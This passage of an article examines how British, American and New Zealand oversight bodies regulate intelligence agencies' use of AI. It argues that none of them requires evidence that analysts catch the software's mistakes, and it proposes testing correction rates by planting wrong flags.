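British agencies intercept communications under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. For the most intrusive powers, a minister and then a Judicial Commissioner must approve a warrant. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects interception at GCHQ and eight other bodies every year. Its inspectors check whether case documents explain why an interception was necessary and how the agency would limit intrusion into privacy.

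In 2024 the office developed a framework for AI, which inspectors now use on their visits. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), it covers AI that supports warrant applications, analyses the data obtained or manages their storage and deletion, including AI features in ordinary office software. IPCO (2025) says it is mainly interested in whether AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate, and how it changes intrusion into privacy. Those are sensible questions for a body that polices intrusion, but an agency could answer them fully without knowing its analysts' correction rate.

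IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel comes closer to asking for such tests. Its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions for people who commission, build or assess AI models, including whether testing is statistically meaningful, who decides how often to retest a model, and whether its results become training data without human intervention. The panel also asks whether people can inspect the results or whether the results arrive too fast, which would have been a good question to ask in Gaza. But it does not ask how many mistakes the inspection catches, and the aid is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality.

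The panel had only six members in 2024. They joined inspections at GCHQ, MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6, partly to build their own knowledge. Computer Weekly questioned whether such a group could be an effective counterweight to agencies with a combined budget of £4.5 billion. IPCO had £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

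Its published counts of "errors" cover failures to comply with the law, so they can't replace a test of how well analysts and software work together. If GCHQ lawfully intercepts a call, software mistranscribes it and an analyst accepts the transcript, the mistake would not normally count.

The Act requires people to authorise intrusions and give reasons. Data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with a broad exemption for national security. Neither requires an agency to produce evidence that its analysts catch the machine's mistakes.

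### Privacy International's criticisms

On 3 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International criticised this system in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. It concluded that the agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The group wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

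Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* argues that models can retain what they learn from personal data and that their reasoning is opaque, which undermines rules written for older systems. It also warns of a shift from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones. Targets are rarer in a whole population than among a known suspect's contacts, so precision falls sharply when software searches the whole population, which supports that concern.

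The group's account of what the agencies do is much weaker. British freedom of information law does not cover the intelligence agencies, so the group relied, as it acknowledges, on public statements, the practices of police forces and foreign agencies, and guesses about what the tools can do. Its legal criticisms don't depend on those guesses, because an exemption is a gap whether or not an agency has used it.

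A ban on automated decisions would not fix weak review. In the example of 1,000 calls, an analyst decided every case, but the result was almost the same as with no analyst.

The government does not appear to have answered the report directly. A week after it came out, Security Minister Dan Jarvis defended the powers at a London conference, arguing that they support public safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called British law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. The committee was writing about AI in general and credited the government with important steps on national security risks.

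### American rules

The main public rule for American analysts is still the AI directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2025. Its provisions on notice, traceability and the right to reject an AI finding make a human responsible for the conclusion, but they do not require agencies to measure how often that person catches a wrong finding.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 left the rules on risk management less settled. It ordered updated AI policies, which could require tests of human review or drop existing requirements to test the software. For now, the public American rules require humans to be responsible but don't require proof that their review works.

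Classified work may go further. NSA's inspector general has the access to ask how often analysts accept or correct the machine's flags, but its published finding on AI concerned only governance, so outsiders can't tell whether it has asked.

### An inspection in New Zealand

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, reviewed the use of AI at the country's security service (NZSIS) and its signals intelligence agency (GCSB). In the public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026), he found that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up work such as triaging large or complex data for people to analyse.

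Horsley also reported that guidance on AI tools was scattered across the agencies' document systems, that some documents described the risks poorly, and that the agencies did not yet have a dedicated risk framework. New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly address AI, and the wider government guidance, which calls for human oversight, audit and evaluation, is hard for secret agencies to follow in full.

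Horsley wrote, "My impression is that there is an understanding" in both agencies that a human must verify machine outputs. The classified version may contain more, but such an understanding doesn't show how often analysts correct those outputs, if they do at all.

Horsley or an IPCO inspector could test this without new technology. They could choose 62 wrong flags themselves, so that the agency can't pick easy ones, and have its staff plant them. They could then ask when the agency last ran such a test and whether it has updated the model since. The result would also be safer to publish than a miss rate, because a correction rate describes how analysts handle false alarms, and a target would learn little from it about which signals the agency misses.
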